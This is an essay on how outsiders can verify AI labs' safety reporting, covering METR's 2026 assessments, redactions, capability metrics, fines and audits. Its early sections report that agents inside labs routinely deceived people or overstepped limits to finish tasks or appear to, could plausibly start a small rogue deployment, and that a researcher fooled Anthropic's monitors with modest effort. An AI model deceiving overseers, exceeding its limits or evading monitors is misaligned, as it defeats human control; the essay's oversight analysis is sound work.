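A lab that reports on its own models usually runs the tests, keeps the records and decides who sees them. In 2026 METR examined how much an outsider can check despite this control, first with four companies at once and then in much more depth at Anthropic. METR could check a good deal of what the labs told it, but its readers could verify much less of METR's own account. Neither exercise was meant to find safety tools that a lab had built and left unused.

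### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR use the models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

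METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

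Readers who relied on system cards would have missed some of this evidence. The companies told METR privately about incidents of misbehaviour, and the METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so METR thought the same attack would be very difficult for current models, which do their hard thinking in writing. A lab's own description of its monitors couldn't have established how easily the researcher could beat them or how difficult the attack would be for a model.

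The companies kept some control over what the public read. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could use. The companies couldn't veto the final report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the project unannounced until it had approved some of its information for release, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

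METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they are wrong. But legislators can't learn from the report which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring.

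### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second project looked more narrowly at how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

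Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence that outsiders can inspect is mainly AECI scores, which gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

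METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not join the project, hasn't seen the unredacted text either.

Anyone who doubts the 80% therefore has to argue from general principles. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the fact that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments, and some of the credit should go to that. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour $L$ and experimental computing $C$:

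$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays the same, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra computing is taken into account. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but that does not cover the computing used for experiments. Anthropic's records could probably resolve much of this disagreement, and METR may already have seen the relevant ones, but its readers can't tell whether it has.

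### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

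Without this right, a reader who found the public evidence thin might have concluded that METR was exaggerating. Readers now know that more evidence exists, but not how strong it is. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Brinsa reports that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

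The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a lab has been. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much lighter piece of work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing from it.

| METR's work | Main evidence | What the companies could do | What they removed |
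|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | Redact their own information, or leave silently | Some supporting details |
| Review of misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact anything, or veto publication | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the best evidence |

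METR had stronger rights in November than in October, and it also saw more information that Anthropic wanted to protect. A rule that simply punished redaction would encourage labs to show evaluators less.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the missing details have commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. This is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which might reveal which lines of research are productive. It's harder to see why every forecast would help a rival, but only Anthropic and METR know what the forecasts contain. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

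In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, also asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He is right that the copying argument is weak here. A copy could leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report in a secure room. In the United States, Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

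Anthropic also influenced what METR investigated. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this too. It also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### Two versions of the same risk report

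Readers can rarely compare what a lab tells the public with what it writes in private. Anthropic's August risk report is an exception, because METR read both the public and private versions and published a review.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, as quoted by Brinsa, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and thought that calling this about 2 would have been more informative than calling it below 2.

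The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. By Cotra's account, Anthropic reaches it when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5 times, some way below the threshold. They would not have known how close the estimate was, or that Anthropic thought it might have crossed the threshold. They also would not have known that Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which is a point in the company's favour.

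METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The public sentence was not false, since a central estimate below 2 is "not yet" 2. The public version also contained a warning, which Benzinga (2026) reported at the time, that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

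Fear of helping rivals doesn't explain this omission very well. An estimate of 1.97 gives rivals no technique to copy, and Anthropic could have redacted the comparison but later let METR publish it. Perhaps staff preferred the tidier sentence. Either way, the public didn't learn the more accurate version until November.

### Which measure of capability to require

METR could reach its estimate partly because Anthropic had scored its internal models on a consistent scale, AECI. A disclosure rule would need a similar scale, but Anthropic runs the AECI tests itself, and its models now do so well on many of them that the scores are less informative.

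Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offered an alternative on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gave probability $p_t$ to the token that actually came next, its loss over $n$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t$$

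and its perplexity is $e^L$. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, or a perplexity of about 2.7. On average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. By the time the company's models began solving open mathematical problems, the loss was about 0.76 and the perplexity about 2.1.

Pachocki admitted that publishing these figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the figures to show that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, which is seven times as fast. Anyone can repeat that calculation, which isn't true of METR's main conclusions about Anthropic. However, the faster fall in loss doesn't mean that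 models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original measurements either, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). One lab's disclosure had led a rival to publish its own within two weeks. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore have the loss figure before the model is finished.

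However, Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss because loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, and because such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. The 15.5-point difference came from later training and is about three times the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

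Evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download, supports the same conclusion. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to the leading labs' closed models.

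A lab that wanted to stay under a limit could game the measure by leaving some kinds of code out of pretraining and teaching them afterwards. The loss would then make the finished model look less capable than it is. A lab that wanted to impress investors could train on text that closely resembles the test. An outside body could prevent some of this by keeping a secret set of text and having an evaluator test models on it inside each lab, which would also make the labs' results comparable.

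No test of a pretrained model can detect what the lab adds later, though. A rule that used loss would have to treat it as an early signal and also require the finished model's results on tests that the lab didn't choose alone. If the final scores rose sharply while the loss barely moved, the regulator would know to ask about the later training.

### Employees, fines and audits

Employees are the easiest check on what labs report. Insiders and internal documents have already revealed, for example, that OpenAI's watermark was ready. But whistleblower laws are better suited to reports of a clear danger or breach than to reports of misleading emphasis. An Anthropic employee who thought in August that "not yet by a factor of 2" gave the wrong impression would have struggled to show that the phrase was a clear danger or breach.

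Sometimes a lab's reports are wrong because nobody inside has noticed a problem. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed by the company, in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes the result as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment of known chemical and biological threats. During those eleven months, an employee could have sincerely told a regulator that the safeguard was in place.

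How well fines deter false statements depends on their size and the chance of being caught. Suppose a lab would save $5 million by leaving an embarrassing fact out of a required report, with a one in ten chance of being caught. A $1 million fine, the maximum in California, would cost it $100,000 on average, so the law gives it little reason to be honest. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would cost a lab with $10 billion in revenue $30 million on average. Damage to the lab's reputation would add to both figures, but the American fines look too small to work alone.

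Investors have a stronger remedy, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its S-1 in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is franker than the August wording. The models had improved since July, so the company might have changed its wording even without the risk of lawsuits.

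Compulsory audits would fix some weaknesses of METR's arrangements. A lab can currently decline outside testing. In September, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Since then it has given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These are substantial steps, but the company could reverse them. From 2028, Illinois's law will require labs to have an auditor and prohibit them from withholding records reasonably necessary for the audit.

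The Illinois audit only checks compliance, however. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An auditor who checked only that the lab had written the promised report on time and included a survey might have passed it.

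A good reviewer can also improve a report before the public sees it. METR (2025), a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, describes how METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence. The process led to several revisions of both the report and the review. Few auditing firms have the expertise to do this, and METR can't review every report. METR also worries that criticising redactions might lose it access to companies in future. An auditor with a legal right of entry wouldn't have that problem, but if the lab chose and paid the auditor, it would still have a reason to please the lab.

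### Finding a safety tool that nobody reported

Outsiders with access to a model can test it for abilities that the lab didn't mention, but they can't find an unused safety tool this way. In 2024, OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but wasn't using it. The watermark had no effect on the text, so even a perfect test of the model would have missed it. Outsiders also can't detect a monitor that a lab has left off.

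The evidence of an unused safety tool is inside the company, in its code, budgets, emails and experiment logs. OpenAI's watermark, for example, left a prototype, accuracy figures and two customer surveys. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company leaves debts off its books. One way they find those debts is by tracing payments made after the end of the year back to the bills they settled. A safety auditor could take a list of the lab's larger safety experiments and ask what became of each one. Any working tool that an experiment produced should appear either in the lab's products or on its list of unused tools.

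Interviews would help if the auditor chose the right people. Suppose 20 of a lab's 1,000 employees know about a shelved monitor, and all 20 work in the 100-person safety department. If the auditor interviews 15 people picked at random from the whole company, the chance of reaching someone who knows is about 26%. If all 15 come from the safety department, the chance is about 97%. The auditor still has to ask a question that brings the monitor to mind, and the employee has to answer honestly.

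A legal duty to list such tools would make both methods more effective. Today, a lab that doesn't disclose an unused tool has usually broken no rule. If an executive had to sign a statement that the list was complete, knowingly leaving out a tool would make that statement false. In California, state law would then protect an employee who reported the omission, as it protects anyone who reports a breach. An evaluator that works with several labs could also ask one of them about a kind of tool it had seen at another, if its confidentiality agreements allowed it.

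A lab determined to hide a tool could probably do so for some time, particularly if the tool was cheap and few people had worked on it. Labs are likely to leave tools out more often because they forgot them or defined "unfinished" too broadly, and a search of the records should catch many of these omissions. Interviews may become less useful as AI agents run more experiments, because there may be no employee who remembers a particular test. The auditor would then depend on the agents' logs, which the lab would have to keep.
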